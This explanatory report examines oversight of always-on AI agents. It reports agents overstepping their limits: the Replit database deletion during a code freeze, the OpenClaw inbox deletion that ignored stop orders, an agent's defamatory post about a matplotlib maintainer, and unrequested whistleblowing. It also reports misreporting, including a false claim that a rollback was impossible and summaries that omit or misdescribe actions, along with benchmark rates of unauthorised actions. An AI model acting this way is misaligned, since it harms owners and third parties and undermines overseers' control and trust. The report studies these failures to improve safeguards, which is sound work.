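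The read-only limit applies to this background research, not to everything a dot does overnight. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and can keep working towards a goal its owner has already set. The owner and the system's checks set the limits for that work. Besides writing Custom Rules, owners can review a dot's work and pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's account of how it makes dots safe describes a separate check before a dot acts. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* also lists action review and approvals among the ways the owner stays in control. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*.

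This design resembles the two filters but is less strict, because a rule in ordinary language leaves more to interpretation than a ledger entry. "You can pay my regular bills" names an action and a purpose, but it has no spending limit or end date, and the dot has to decide whether the builder's invoice counts as regular. How much the dot does on its own also depends heavily on which actions count as sensitive. Sending an invoice evidently did in the early tester's case, since the dot waited for approval. Moving a private appointment might not, and the owner may find that out only when the dot moves one without asking.

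The documentation for Anthropic's Claude Code describes a more mechanical system. In its standard manual mode, the agent could read files without approval but needed approval to edit them or run most commands. Approval for edits lasted until the session ended, while approval for a type of command could last for the whole project. Users could also write rules to allow a command, ask about it or deny it, and a denial overrode the other two. The software matches these rules against the command itself, without a model interpreting what the user meant. This makes the rules predictable, but the agent can easily get around them by accident. For example, a rule against the delete command won't necessarily stop the agent from running a script that deletes the same files. In the automatic mode that has since become the default, a separate classifier checks actions before they run, which brings Claude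 Code closer to OpenAI's design.

When Google introduced Gemini Agent in November 2025, it drew a boundary similar to OpenAI's: the agent would ask for confirmation before critical actions such as purchases and messages. All three companies give agents more freedom to read than to act. They differ more in who decides which actions are risky. Claude Code's users can decide this command by command, whereas an owner whose agent asks before "sensitive" or "critical" actions relies mostly on the company's definition of those words.

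### What the companies tell their models

Permission settings can't cover every case, so companies also publish rules for how their models should behave when no instruction applies. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, and its *our approach to the model spec* explains that in agentic work the model should fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. It also commits OpenAI to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. An agent that invented tasks to keep its owner opening the app would break that commitment.

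The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec treats controlling side effects and staying within bounds as ways to limit the damage from mistakes. It asks for an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the subgoals the model may pursue, the acceptable side effects (including time and money spent) and when it must pause. Every scope also needs a timer or another way to ensure that the activity eventually stops, which is especially relevant to an always-on agent. The model should prefer reversible methods, such as saving a backup before it changes a file, and should tell people about significant side effects, if possible before they happen.

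Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. Under it, Claude should behave like a conscientious professional, which includes staying within the scope of what people have asked and authorised it to do. Claude should hold unrequested actions to a higher standard than requested ones. If it disagrees with an instruction, it should raise concerns or decline to continue, and avoid drastic action on its own. The constitution also has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create biological weapons. Anthropic describes these as limits on the acceptable actions rather than considerations to weigh, like Tang and colleagues' filters. But the list covers catastrophes, so for a gym membership Claude has to work out what its scope is and whether the owner would object.

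The newest is Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page document released on 14 September that aims to keep people in meaningful control (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft opened the draft to public consultation and has yet to train models on it. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

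All three companies hold that a good result doesn't excuse a model for exceeding its authority, but they differ on how to treat a model that does too little. OpenAI tells its model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking a question, and generally to help on a reasonable assumption if it can't ask. Anthropic treats excessive caution as a real risk, comparable to the risk of doing harm. Its advice also suits an overnight agent particularly well. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to ask a question and keep working, or make its choices clear and reversible. It should be most willing to pause just before a destructive action. Microsoft's ordering settles conflicts between finishing a task and obeying a rule, but it doesn't discourage needless caution, so a model could satisfy it while abandoning many of its tasks at the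 first sign of doubt.

These approaches could lead to different behaviour in the case of the $9 coat. Suppose the owner has asked the agent to "look after the shop overnight" and can't be reached. Under OpenAI's rules, the agent could reasonably hide the listing if the agreed scope covers changes to listings, because the change is easy to reverse and the owner will hear about it in the morning. Anthropic's rules probably lead to the same choice, though Claude would have more room to infer the scope from the instruction. Under Microsoft's draft, much depends on whether the owner's silence about listings counts as a rule. If the owner had written "never change a listing without asking me", the agent would leave the coat on sale and keep ringing the owner under all three sets of rules.

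## Recorded cases of agents doing more than they were asked

In July 2025 and again in February 2026, agents deleted data after their users had explicitly told them to wait for approval. Also that February, an agent published an attack on a stranger that its owner says he never ordered.

### Replit's agent and the production database

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he was building an app for its members with Replit's coding agent, which writes software from descriptions in ordinary language. He declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing. By SaaStr's count, he warned it eleven times in capital letters.

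The agent could still reach the production database, which held the app's real data. Lemkin had assumed that testing used a separate database, but according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit at the time used the same one for previews, testing and the live app. After nine days, some queries returned nothing, and the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent confirmed the deletion and wrote that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, wouldn't work. That was false, and Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. Heise reports that he still lost about 100 hours of work.

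The failure was in the permission. Lemkin had withdrawn it in words, but the software still gave the agent the same access. His wishes were clear, so a better estimate of them would not have helped. The agent also made an unusual mistake about reversibility by describing a recoverable loss as permanent. An owner who believed this might have given up on recovering the data.

The agent's explanation was that it had panicked. This is poor evidence, because a language model asked to explain its behaviour can write a plausible story without any record of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more useful explanation for the false claim about recovery. According to TechTarget, he said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs".

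Replit gave the agent those documents, made it easier to restore earlier versions, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Most importantly, it separated the development database from the live one. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, so the same commands would delete test data. SaaStr points out that none of these changes truly enforces a code freeze. But unlike another warning in capitals, the separation protects the live data however the agent interprets an instruction.

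### An inbox too big for the instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to go through her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can leave working around the clock. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails.

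Yue noticed because the agent was sending its commands to her phone as it ran them. A screenshot in Willison (2026) shows her asking at 6:00 what it was doing, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continued working through every message older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. Yue had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent to shut it down.

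Goldman (2026) reports that Yue lost her entire inbox, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. At least one command in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, so she could probably have recovered many of them. Other people have reportedly lost more. An agent with access to a production server erased months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes.

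According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. When a session outgrows that limit, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out the condition about waiting.

The workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox, but the agent never needed to compress anything there. If Yue had seen 30 clean runs, she could reasonably have concluded that the failure rate was below 10%, because an agent that failed 10% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of 30 clean runs (0.9³⁰). That conclusion would hold only for inboxes like the test one.

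Some doubt remains about the cause. Yue had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one. When she asked whether it remembered the rule, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). That could mean the rule had survived, but her question restated it, and models often agree with a user who is upset, so the reply is weak evidence.

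If she is right, the agent failed because it lost the rule, and the remedy is to store the rule outside the conversation. For example, separate software could check a permission setting before every deletion, and that setting would remain when the conversation was summarized. The agent told Yue afterwards that it had written the rule into its own memory, but this helps only if it later reads the rule and follows it.

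The ignored messages were a separate fault, which OpenClaw's developers appear to have addressed quickly. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), a test version numbered 24 February added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. The entry doesn't mention Yue, but those are two of the three orders she typed. Her third, "Stop don't do anything", might still fail, because the whole message has to match a phrase on the list.

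### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. To cope with a flood of poor AI-written code, the maintainers require a person who understands each change to take part in submitting it. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement in response to a request. Willison notes that the request was labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for work suited to newcomers. Shambaugh closed the submission.

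The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he writes that the agent presented invented details as fact. He found the post quickly because the agent linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code.

The agent's owner came forward anonymously later that month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he had told the agent to schedule its own jobs for finding projects, submitting code and checking for mentions of itself. It had its own accounts and ran on an isolated machine. A file describing its personality included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Call things out". The file also said not to be offensive or leak private information, and that "everything else is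 fair game". The owner says he gave the agent little day-to-day guidance and did not order the post or read it before publication.

The activity log is consistent with his story. Shambaugh found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. This pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, though a person could still have sent it an instruction.

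The agent did not clearly exceed its owner's permission. He let it publish a blog, encouraged it to be combative and set almost no limits. It did misread his wishes, since he wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source projects, and insulting the people who review contributions works against that goal. Its worse failure was misjudging the harm to Shambaugh, who had never agreed to deal with it. Apart from a vague line about not being offensive, nothing in its instructions required it to consider him. Running the agent on an isolated machine protected the owner's files but could not protect Shambaugh's reputation.

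The agent later apologised, but people had already read the post, and about a quarter of those who commented on the dispute sided with the agent. The owner told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days. No company could easily have stopped it, because OpenClaw runs on people's own computers and the owner had rotated between models from several companies so that none of them saw everything the agent did. Shambaugh asked the owner to shut it down, and the agent's account is no longer active on GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

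### How often agents overstep

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns 44 real cases of agents doing more than they were asked into 286 test tasks. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that the user did not authorise. The software does not block the unauthorised actions, but the agent never needs them to finish the task. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses requests to go beyond the assignment.

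The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of those runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst.

| Comparison | Share of runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
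| Action causes direct harm / causes none | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Attacker's planted instruction / ordinary pressure of the task | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |

The agents overstepped about as often when doing so caused direct harm as when it did not. The difference was small and not statistically significant, whereas an agent that weighed consequences well would overstep much less often when it caused harm. The agents also overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than when an attacker had planted an instruction for them to find, so protection against attackers would leave most of the problem in place. An unauthorised action occurred in 19.1% of the completed runs, so finishing the job did not show that the agent had stayed within its authority. In one unfinished run, the user had asked for this quarter's target figure, and the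 agent left its workspace and read a private finance file.

Agents that consulted the user overstepped less, even after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach, because some tasks may make the boundary easier to see, which would lead an agent both to ask and to hold back. An agent can also ask about one thing and overstep on another, and one in seven of the runs with a question still included an unauthorised action.

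Zhang and colleagues write that a user can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of every five delegated tasks, but this holds only if everyday tasks resemble those in their benchmark. They built it around situations where agents had already gone wrong. If only one everyday task in 50 contained such a situation, an agent with the same 19.2% rate would overstep in about 0.4% of its tasks, which is still once every 13 days at 20 tasks a day. The benchmark may also understate the problem, because it counts only the unauthorised actions listed for each task. Its tasks also last no more than five minutes, while an always-on agent has months in which to go beyond what it was permitted to do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 44 of 695 failures between people and agents as "overextension of delegated authority", and links 28 of the 44 to agents that carried access from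 earlier tasks into later activities.

Newer models can do much better on particular tests. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. These rates aren't comparable with the 19.2%, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to overstep. Mythos 5.2 also stated more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

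Behaviour of this kind apparently helped prevent one model's release. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

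### Reporting wrongdoing without permission

Agents sometimes overreach for reasons that many people would admire. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety tests, describes simulated workplaces in which the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as faked drug-trial results. Although nobody had asked it to report anything, it sometimes locked users out of their systems or wrote to journalists and the police when it had access to email and a command line, and instructions to take initiative.

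The argument for allowing this is that faked trial results can kill patients, and an agent may be the only honest party that has seen them. The argument against depends largely on how often the agent would be wrong. Suppose agents work at 100,000 companies, of which 100 are committing serious fraud. The agents recognise 90% of the frauds and wrongly suspect 1% of honest companies. They would send 90 correct reports and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of the accused companies would be guilty. An agent also sees only some of the records, and someone who wanted to hurt a company could plant evidence.

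Later tests raised concerns about false reports. In October 2025, Anthropic researchers tested models from several companies with an automated tool called Petri. Some models tried to report conduct that was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, Claude should for now basically rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, though it may object or stop work. This rule is stronger evidence of what Anthropic wants from later models than of how they behave under pressure.

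### Problems an agent sees and doesn't mention

Suppose an agent is sorting its owner's mail and reads that the card paying for their home insurance has expired. It files the email under "Insurance" without telling the owner. Two months later a pipe bursts, and the owner has no cover.

The owner will probably blame the insurer or themselves. They may never learn that the agent had read the warning, and nothing in its log looks like a fault. If they had asked it only to sort, the agent did exactly what it was told, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it should have mentioned the warning. A harmful silence is usually harder to trace than overreach such as emptying an inbox, because the only evidence is a loss that could have had several other causes.

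This distorts any count of incidents. Suppose agents make 100 harmful deletions and 100 equally harmful silences. Owners notice 80 of the deletions and 10 of the silences, and the press covers a tenth of each. The published record would then contain eight deletions and one silence. Press coverage matters because public databases depend on it. Yue's case involved a senior employee of Meta and a widely shared post, yet the AI Incident Database created its entry, *Incident 1542* (2026), almost four months after the event and based it on a single news report.

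Users' complaints are not a much better measure. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville et al., 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect. In 7.5% of these, the agent acted outside the task, and in 4.2% it took a consequential step without asking. Only 1.2% were complaints about needless requests for permission. None of the study's 23 categories covers an agent that notices a problem and fails to mention it. The closest categories cover agents that stop before finishing and agents that give in to a user despite contrary evidence.

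The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 gave a specific example, and the answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. When the researchers described the categories, at least one participant recognised each one from experience. How often people posted about a failure had almost no relation to how many participants had met it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Participants also rated the more serious failures as harder to notice. Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, so the individual figures are rough, but complaints are clearly a poor guide even to failures that users can see, and must be a worse guide to cases where an agent stayed silent.

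Simulations give better evidence because the researchers know what the agent should have done. In the Proactivity-Gym tests by Oh and colleagues, agents often made no valid attempt at tasks their users had delegated. That result doesn't isolate the case of the insurance email, because an agent may also stay silent if it never found the relevant record. A tester has to check whether the agent opened the record before deciding to do nothing to tell the two cases apart.

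An owner could estimate how often an agent wrongly stays silent by checking a random sample of the emails it handled without comment. Suppose there are 1,000 such emails in a month, and the owner reads 100 and finds two that deserved a message. The best estimate for the month is 20, but the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about three to 70. Narrowing that range would require reading several hundred emails, which is a lot of work for someone who got an agent to avoid reading them.

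## Oversight when nobody approves each action

Anthropic describes always-on agents as taking actions "without direct supervision", and much of what they do happens without anyone approving it first. Suppose an agent finds the forgotten invoice at two in the morning. If it needs approval before sending anything, the invoice waits until the owner wakes up, but otherwise the publication may receive a bill the owner never meant to send, hours before the owner can object.

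### What disappears with the approval step

An approval step gives the agent information it lacks. Before the agent sends a publication an invoice for an article, for example, the owner may remember agreeing by phone to write it for free, which no email mentions. Approval also lets the owner refuse, even without a reason the agent could have guessed. And it makes the owner accountable, because they can't tell the publication they knew nothing about an invoice they approved.

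The expected-utility rule covers the information and the refusal, since both affect whether the invoice goes out, but it leaves out who is accountable for the invoice.

Without an approval step or any other way to ask, the agent can only send the invoice or do nothing. With the original utilities, those choices are equally good when:

*p* = 0.9 − 0.7*p*

This gives *p* = 0.9/1.7, or about 0.529. An agent that could ask needed a probability of 0.824 to send the invoice. If a wrong invoice is worth −5, the condition becomes 6*p* − 5 = 0.9 − 0.7*p*, and the threshold falls from 0.974 to 5.9/6.7, or about 0.881.

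The agent therefore acts on weaker evidence, although a wrong invoice does as much harm as before. It used to ask when it was 40% or 60% sure that the owner wanted an invoice sent. Now it sends the invoice at 60%, and two in five of those invoices are unwanted. At 40% it does nothing, so the owner never bills for some work they wanted to bill for.

The arithmetic is right if sending and doing nothing really are the only choices. Often they aren't, because the agent can hold the invoice and ask at breakfast. If the delay costs 0.05 whatever the answer, waiting is worth 0.65 + 0.15*p*, and the agent needs to be almost as sure as before:

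| What the agent can do besides sending or dropping the invoice | Threshold for sending, if a wrong invoice is worth 0 | Threshold for sending, if a wrong invoice is worth −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask now | 82.4% | 97.4% |
| Wait and ask at breakfast | 76.5% | 96.6% |
| Nothing else | 52.9% | 88.1% |

An agent may also lack permission to send invoices, in which case it can only leave a draft. The danger is greatest when a developer removes an approval step to save time and the agent treats the missing step as a reason to decide immediately. It will then apply the 52.9% threshold to invoices that could easily have waited six hours.

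### How much approval was worth

Losing the approval step matters less if people were approving without looking. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code can't show whether they were.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked to approve them. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

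The testers weren't working on their own projects, so an owner guarding a real mailbox would probably do better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic published the result while announcing that most users would no longer see these prompts by default, so it had a reason to favor a low rate. Even so, the true rate could be several times higher and still be poor. If the owner in the invoice example caught only 13.6% of unwanted invoices, asking would never be the best choice under either set of utilities, and removing the approval step would barely reduce protection.

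The decline over a session suggests asking less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and compares a hypothetical safeguard that asks five times with one that asks hundreds of times, with a malicious action among the routine requests. The testers' figures allow a rough comparison. If people refuse 17% of dangerous actions when they see few prompts and 5% when they see many, a safeguard that asks rarely will stop more dangerous actions than one that always asks, as long as it asks about more than about 29% of them (0.05/0.17). Attackers can also exploit fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a warning from Google DeepMind about attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

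People examine some requests more closely than others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Many of those rejected plans probably reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a danger the user spotted. But a plan explains what is about to happen, which a single command often doesn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and links 31 of them to prompts that showed a command without its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything. In 80 of the 290 reports, including some of those 31, the user had turned on automatic approval.

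Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people let Claude Code run without any approvals more often as they gained experience, from about 20% of the time among those with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

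Anthropic takes this as a sign that people come to trust the agent and move from approving each action to watching and interrupting when needed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions by software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. The extra interruptions favour Anthropic's interpretation, although experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correcting. Either way, somebody has to be at the screen to interrupt. The figures come from interactive sessions in which the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so they are weak evidence about an agent that works while its owner sleeps.

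Human involvement also falls as tasks get more complex. When customers' agents acted through Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

Claude stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval or confirmation before an action in only 11%. Such questions can supply much of the information that an approval step would, if somebody is there to answer. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Some companies now have a second AI model judge risky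 actions in the person's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with this kind of review.

### Limits, delays and ways to undo

An owner who won't approve each action can still restrict the agent beforehand, slow it down, or check and correct its work later. Each measure leaves some mistakes untouched:

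| Measure | What it helps with | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow standing permission | Kinds of action that the owner never allowed | A bad choice among allowed actions |
| Spending and rate limits | Large totals and runaway repetition | One small action that does great harm |
| Delay with a cancel window | Mistakes that the owner notices in time | Anything that goes out while the owner is asleep |
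| Activity log | Finding out what the agent did | Entries that nobody reads |
| Digest | A quick check of the main events | Whatever the agent leaves out |
| Undo | Damage to files and settings | What other people have already read or done |
| Stop control | Further harm, once someone notices | Harm already done |

Suppose the owner writes, "You may bill publications I've billed before, for published articles, at the agreed fee, up to $800." Software that enforced this rule would block an invoice to a stranger or one for $8,000, but it would allow an invoice for an article the owner had promised to write for free. The agent still has to judge whether the owner wants each invoice sent, and if it can't ask or wait, it will use the lower threshold to decide.

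Spending and rate limits are useful because they don't depend on the agent's judgment. If a fault leads the agent to bill all 300 people in the address book, a limit of five invoices a night means only five people get one that night. But those five may include the best client. Spending limits also don't prevent harmful actions that cost no money, such as sending an angry letter to a landlord.

With a cancel window, the agent announces that it will send an invoice at a set time unless the owner objects. The owner only has to respond to mistakes, but still has to read every notice to find them. Suppose the owner has a 60% chance of seeing the notice in time and, after seeing it, an 80% chance of recognising an unwanted invoice. The window then stops 48% of unwanted invoices. A window from 2 to 4 a.m. would stop hardly any, so the window should include hours when the owner is awake and likely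 to check. The agent must also already have permission to send the invoice, because a lack of objection doesn't count as consent.

Developers can use the delay for automatic checks too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Cordon, which holds an agent's outgoing actions in a staging area and checks them before release. Such a check could compare the invoice with the contract and catch a wrong fee, but it couldn't catch an error that only a phone call would reveal.

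Undoing something outside the owner's files usually takes a second action that counteracts the first, such as a credit note for an invoice. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that developers classify each action in advance by whether a counteraction would work fully, partly or not at all, and that the agent need explicit authorisation for actions in the last group. A credit note works only partly, because it cancels the invoice but the client has still read a demand for money it didn't owe.

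*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that persist between sessions, calls rollback the rarest capability and says it is even rarer for completed payments and deletions. One difficulty is that the agent has to record how to reverse an action when it takes it. If it deletes a file without saving a copy, the owner can use a good log to see what was lost but not to recover it.

Restoring a faulty agent to an earlier saved state can make it repeat its mistake. If a developer returns the agent to yesterday's state, the agent loses its record of sending an invoice today and may send it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that several 2026 projects found this problem, and that the remedy is to keep a separate record of which actions have already reached the outside world.

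A stop control has to work even when the agent ignores messages, as Summer Yue's did. Someone also has to notice the problem to use it, so an overnight agent needs an alarm or an automatic pause, for instance after its fifth invoice in an hour. Stopping can leave a job half done. An agent that halts while moving a meeting may have told only three of the six guests the new time.

### Logs, digests and how often to look

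Most owners will not read an entire log, but a digest shows them only what the agent included. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with automatic records of their actions in 5,851 real sessions. The average message referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the record.

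Leaving out most actions is often sensible, since nobody wants a list of every file an agent opened. A bigger concern is that the messages covered about the same share of the work whether or not the session later needed human correction, so an owner can't tell from a digest's coverage whether something went wrong. As the work departed further from the agent's stated plan, the messages also resembled that plan more closely. An owner may therefore be most likely to read about what the agent intended when it did something else.

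The study couldn't establish how often the messages were false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the records supported the agents' statements, but in a sample of 99 it accepted 66 and a human reader accepted only 36, so they drew no conclusion from its verdicts. False reports do occur, and *HANSEL* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent whose summary describes a product that meets every requirement, although the agent had failed to apply the right filters and had missed another suitable product.

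People who check the details still miss errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 employees of a large technology company run three tasks at once with a web-browsing agent. Ten of the 12 finished attempts to calculate the savings from aquarium passes were wrong, as were five of the ten finished attempts to collect recipes. One person believed the agent's account that it had added three items to a food order, but the browser showed only two. An owner needs a log recorded by the surrounding software, because an agent's own account of its steps may contain the same mistakes as its digest.

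A better display may not solve the problem. In a later study with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy, but the added confidence is worrying. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an eye-tracking study of people checking an agent's programming work, separates how careful people think they were from what they did to check and from whether they fixed the fault. A vendor that surveys its customers learns only how careful they think they were.

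How often the owner looks also matters. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, 0.5% of them are wrong, and the owner reviews its work once a week:

200 × 7 × 0.005 = 7

Suppose an agent takes 1,400 actions a week, seven of them wrong, and its owner checks the log once a week. By the time the owner checks, the errors will be three and a half days old on average. Reading all 1,400 entries at ten seconds each would take almost four hours. If the owner reads 100 at random instead, there is about a 60% chance that they see none of the seven errors. Errors may also come in clusters. After a month with no wrong messages, one misunderstanding about which clients are still active could produce 50 in a week.

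The best interval depends on what a review costs and how quickly undiscovered mistakes do damage. If the agent makes *w* mistakes a day, each does *h* of harm for every day it goes unnoticed, and each review costs *r*, then reviewing every *T* days has an average daily cost of:

*r*/*T* + *w* × *h* × *T*/2

The cost is lowest when:

*T* = √(2*r* / (*w* × *h*))

The agent in the example makes one mistake a day. If a review costs $20 of the owner's time and each mistake does $2.50 of harm a day until it is found, the owner should review every four days. At $40 of harm a day, they should review daily. This assumes that every review finds every mistake, which the browser study gives good reason to doubt. The formula also applies only to harm that grows while nobody notices. A wrong invoice to a valued client does most of its damage when the client reads it, and reviewing more often won't prevent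 that.

### Who answers for the action

If an agent sends an invoice that nobody approved, the owner can say that the agent sent it, and the agent's vendor can say that the owner gave the agent permission. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes oversight, which can stop an action, from governance, which "makes an organization answer for it". Governance requires a record of who authorised the action, someone who may question it and a way to repair the harm. The log should therefore record which permission the agent relied on and when the owner gave it, as well as the fact that the invoice was sent.

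Approval can put responsibility on the wrong person. Someone who approved "python3 setup.py" takes the blame for effects the prompt never showed them. A fairer division would hold owners responsible for mistakes they could have expected from the permission they gave, and vendors responsible for misleading digests, stop controls that fail and risky defaults that owners never saw.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but not approval of every action. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to monitor the system, understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and halt the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of any tendency to rely on the system too much. The article comes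 closest to an approval step for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties haven't started. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, last updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

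Most personal assistants probably fall outside Article 14. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that a system's intended purpose is critical to its classification, and that Annex III covers uses in areas such as human resources, personal insurance and financial risk scoring. An agent that sorts mail and sends invoices has no such purpose. If its vendor promoted it for ranking job applicants, the high-risk rules would probably apply. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that human involvement doesn't affect classification under the draft guidelines, so adding an approval step wouldn't avoid those rules.

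### Whether checking afterwards is enough

Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In its sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also accepts logging and a later check for low-risk steps, and generally reserves previews and approval for high-impact ones. Many developers already review an agent's output afterwards, and those interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) discussed this more than any other form of oversight.

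At the 0.8% rate, the agent that takes 200 actions a day would take about 11 irreversible actions a week. An owner who approved only those would answer about 11 prompts instead of 1,400, and would be much more likely to read them. The owner could check the other actions afterwards.

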